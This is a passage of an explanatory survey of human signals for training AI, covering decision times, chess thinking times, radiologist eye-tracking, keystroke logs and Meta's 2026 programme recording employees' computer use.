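The learned reward can also help choose among finished attempts. When Fanconi and colleagues had a model write 16 solutions and used the reward to rank them, the two Llama models did better than with a random ranking, but the Qwen models showed no significant improvement.

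A discriminator might learn to recognise how people write instead of how they reason. For the larger Llama model, the reward had a correlation of 0.27 with whether the answer was right, and a weaker one with layout features. Some of the correlation with correct answers came from wrong solutions that Fanconi and colleagues made by flipping plus and minus signs or changing numbers, and labelled as not written by an expert. Without these solutions, the model's accuracy was 31 per cent instead of 49. So part of the discriminator's ability to detect mistakes came from the researchers' changes and not from the experts' solutions.

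The expert solutions contain no failed attempts. The discriminator learns from them which steps an expert would write down, and it learns what to reject by training on another model's writing.

### How long a decision takes

A choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. People usually decide faster when the preference is strong, and psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, a person who compares two options gathers evidence that wobbles at random but drifts towards the better one. The person decides when the evidence reaches one of two thresholds, one for each option. If u is the difference in value between the options and a is the distance to each threshold, then

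P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2au))

average decision time = (a / u) · tanh(au)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. When u is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the difference in scores multiplied by 2a. The table uses a = 1 and counts time in seconds.

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the first option | Average decision time |
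|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 s |

The last two rows show why decision time is useful. A person who faces the same choice 20 times will probably pick the first option every time in both cases, so the choices hardly distinguish the two cases. But the decisions take twice as long in one as in the other.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) turns this into a method. The formulas imply that

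average choice / average decision time = u / a

if the first option counts as +1 and the second as −1. In the third row, the average choice is 0.964, and dividing by 0.48 gives 2. The method calculates this ratio for each pair of options and then fits a straight-line model that predicts it from the options' features. One of the paper's examples is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product it recommends. The skips look alike, but a slow skip suggests that the customer was tempted.

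The researchers tested the method in simulations based on three datasets of real people's choices and response times. A program had a fixed amount of the simulated person's time to find their favourite option. On all three datasets, it made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

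However, the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model, with settings estimated from the real participants, so the results show how much response times would help if the model were right. Real response times also include time spent distracted, and the paper warns that they may be unreliable when people answer questions online for pay.

A slow decision can also reflect caution. When the difference in value between the options is 1, a person takes 0.76 seconds on average if their caution, a, is 1, and 1.93 seconds if it is 2. The method estimates value divided by caution (u/a), so it can rank the options for one person but can't show that one person's preference is stronger than another's.

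Several later papers use response times to train reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them as a sign of how strong a preference is, and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) designs the training so that small errors in modelling the times don't distort the learned reward. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only examples of a new person's choices can't always adapt to that person's preferences. Adding response times solves this problem if people decide as the drift-diffusion model describes and several people with the same preferences answer each question.

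### Thinking time in chess

The drift-diffusion model describes quick comparisons. A chess player who spends a minute on a move is probably calculating instead, so the time shows which positions the player thought were worth examining further.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million games from the website Lichess. They treated each game as a text in which the moves are the tokens. At every position, Allie predicts the human player's next move, how many seconds the player will take, and who will win. Training reduces the sum of three errors:

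loss = − log p(move played) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

Allie's first choice matched the human player's move 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.6 per cent for Maia, an earlier chess program trained on human games. Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with players' actual times, so the predictions account for about half the variation. How long people think therefore depends a good deal on the position and the course of the game.

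Zhang and colleagues then used the predicted times to control a search like AlphaZero's. Allie simulates more continuations where a person would think for longer. They tested Allie in games against people on Lichess and compared it with two other versions, one that searches equally at every move and one that doesn't search at all. Allie was meant to play at its opponent's level, so the table gives the average gap between its strength and its opponents' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher than their opponent can expect to score about 64 per cent.

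| Version of Allie | Average gap | Strength against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 points | 2136 |
| 50 simulations for every move | 80 points | 2318 |
| 50 on average, more where people think longer | 49 points | 2528 |

The last two versions do the same amount of computation, and against the best players the one guided by human thinking time was about 200 points stronger. This is good evidence that human pauses contain usable judgement about when to think. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare Allie with a program that searches more whenever its own choice of move is uncertain, so the result doesn't show that human pauses are the best guide.

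The recorded time doesn't show what a player was considering. Two players may both spend 20 seconds on a position, one checking a sacrifice and the other deciding between two quiet moves. Some opponents also complained that Allie took a long time when there was only one reasonable move. The games were all blitz, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Zhang and colleagues point out that far fewer slow games are available online to learn from, although people think hardest in those games.

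### Where radiologists look

An eye tracker records a person's *fixations*, the places where their eyes rest. Radiologists are convenient to study because they look at an image on a screen and often dictate their findings as they go.

*Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* (Karargyris, Kashyap and colleagues, 2021) describes EGD-CXR, a dataset of 1,083 chest X-rays read by one radiologist over about two months, with his gaze data and dictated reports. A third of the patients had pneumonia, a third had heart failure, and a third had normal X-rays. The radiologist didn't know why each patient had been X-rayed, and he named pneumonia and heart failure much less often than the doctors who had written the original reports. Some of the judgement in an ordinary report therefore depends on information that is not in the image and that gaze data cannot supply.

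*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a second dataset, REFLACX, in which five radiologists also drew ellipses around the abnormalities. According to *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion*, all five read the same 59 X-rays in a first trial, and each read about 500 on their own in the main phase.

To use this data, researchers have to connect a fixation with a finding. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* uses the radiologist's dictation to do this. When the radiologist mentions a finding, a program adds up the fixations around that moment to make a heatmap of where the finding probably is. The researchers tried many time windows, some starting 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds before the mention and others at the start of the recording. A short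 window can miss the glance in which the radiologist discovered the problem, while a long one includes fixations on unrelated places.

Karargyris and colleagues report that networks trained to recognise disease performed better when they were also trained on the gaze data. Such gains are hard to measure precisely on so few images. A later study, *Improving disease classification performance and explainability of deep learning models in radiology*, used 1,017 of the X-rays and kept a tenth for testing, so a difference of one percentage point in accuracy amounts to about one image.

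Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, worked on a larger scale, training a model called GazeX on more than 30,000 frames of gaze data from five radiologists. The model learned both where they looked and in what order. GazeX answered 65.1 per cent of questions about X-rays correctly, the best result among the models compared. When asked to locate what a sentence described in an image, it gave answers that overlapped with the correct area 42 per cent more on average than those of two groups of general-purpose models. It did about as well as models trained on hand-drawn boxes around the findings. Since gaze data comes from radiologists' normal work, this could save much of the effort of drawing boxes. But the models differ in more than their use of gaze, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the eye tracking.

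A fixation shows what a radiologist paid attention to, but not what they concluded. If a radiologist looks at a faint shadow near the heart for two seconds and doesn't mention it, they may have decided it was a normal blood vessel, suspected a tumour and then ruled it out, or failed to notice anything odd. The recording looks the same in all three cases, even though the second involves an abandoned line of reasoning and the third is a mistake that a model should not copy. A later diagnosis might expose the mistake, but not why a radiologist dismissed the shadow.

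### Edits and keystrokes

Writers and programmers leave a more readable record of what they rejected. For *ScholaWrite* (2025), ten graduate students in computer science installed a browser extension that recorded every keystroke while they wrote research papers in Overleaf, an online editor. Each entry in the dataset contains the text before and after a change and a label for the intention behind it, such as "fluency" for fixing a misspelt word.

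This record keeps what the published paper leaves out, including sentences that the student tried and deleted. But annotators assigned the student's intentions afterwards, by looking at the writing. They can easily see why a student corrects a spelling mistake, but it is harder to tell whether a student deleted a whole paragraph because the argument was wrong or because it was right but too long for the page limit. An idea that the student dismissed before typing it leaves at most a pause in the record.

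A program's revision history is similar to a keystroke log but less detailed. Unlike a keystroke log, it can include the reason for a change, in a note like the one Torvalds wrote. But programmers save versions only now and then, so it omits anything they tried and deleted in between.

### Recording people at work

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it would record how they use their work computers. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* lists what the software collects: mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes, menu use and occasional screenshots. The software, called Model Capability Initiative, runs in certain work applications and websites.

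Meta wants its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI agents that can operate a computer. According to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees’ Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI*, which draws on a Reuters report, an internal memo said the company's models struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. So the programme aims mainly at routine skills. But recordings of engineers at work would also show which files they opened and closed again, and which fixes they tried and undid. This resembles the idea of giving every mathematician a camera, though the recordings would not capture conversations.

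Employees objected to having no choice. When someone asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered that there was no such option on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Bosworth had also written that the company was working towards a future in which AI agents do most of the work and people direct and review them. Meta was preparing to lay off about a tenth of its workforce at the time, according to TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents*, so employees had reason to fear that they were training their replacements.

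Privacy was the other main objection, since keystrokes and screenshots can include private messages, passwords or health information. Meta replied that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data only to train models. It also said the data wouldn't affect performance reviews and managers couldn't see it.

More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. In early June, Meta made some concessions, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought the company was unlikely to grant every exemption request.

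Later that month, Meta paused all recording because data the software had collected from employees had become visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project*, 2026). Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* that nobody knew how long the pause would last. The leak undermined Meta's assurances about access. Token Runner found contradictory accounts of whether any model had trained on the recordings, so nobody outside Meta can say how useful they were for training.

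The law on such recording differs between countries. TechRadar reports that American companies generally only have to tell employees about the monitoring. Artvoice reports that German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime, and that Italy bans electronic monitoring of employees' productivity. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thinks a programme like Meta's would probably violate the European Union's data protection law.

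### Comparing the signals

The table compares what each signal costs, what it leaves unclear, and whether it includes options that the expert rejected.

| Signal | Cost | What remains unclear | Rejected options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between pairs | Experts' time, though little for each pair | Why they preferred one option, and how strongly | One per choice, but the researcher supplied it |
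| Demonstrations | Low if written solutions already exist | Which of many possible goals the expert had | None in a finished solution |
| Decision time | Almost nothing if software already records it | Whether the person was unsure, cautious, distracted or calculating | None |
| Gaze | An eye tracker and experts' time | What the expert concluded about the place they looked at | Some, mixed with normal areas and oversights |
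| Edits and keystrokes | Low to record, high to label | Why the writer deleted something | Those that the writer typed |
| Screen recordings at work | Low per hour, but with serious costs to privacy | What the person was trying to do | Those that the person tried on the computer |

The easiest signals to collect come from activities that computers already record. Zhang and colleagues could download millions of games with decision times, whereas Choung and colleagues needed several months to collect about 5,000 choices. However, decision times are among the least informative signals about what the person rejected. Keystroke logs and gaze data contain more of the expert's abandoned ideas, but someone has to separate those from typing mistakes or routine glances.

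Signals can be more informative in combination. Knowing that an expert chose quickly between two molecules adds information to the choice itself, and a radiologist's long look at a shadow is easier to interpret if they say "probably just a vessel" at the same time. Many radiologists can provide this combined record without changing how they work, because they already dictate their reports. A mathematician who works silently with pen and paper would have to talk, type or wear an eye tracker to leave a similar record, and might then work differently.
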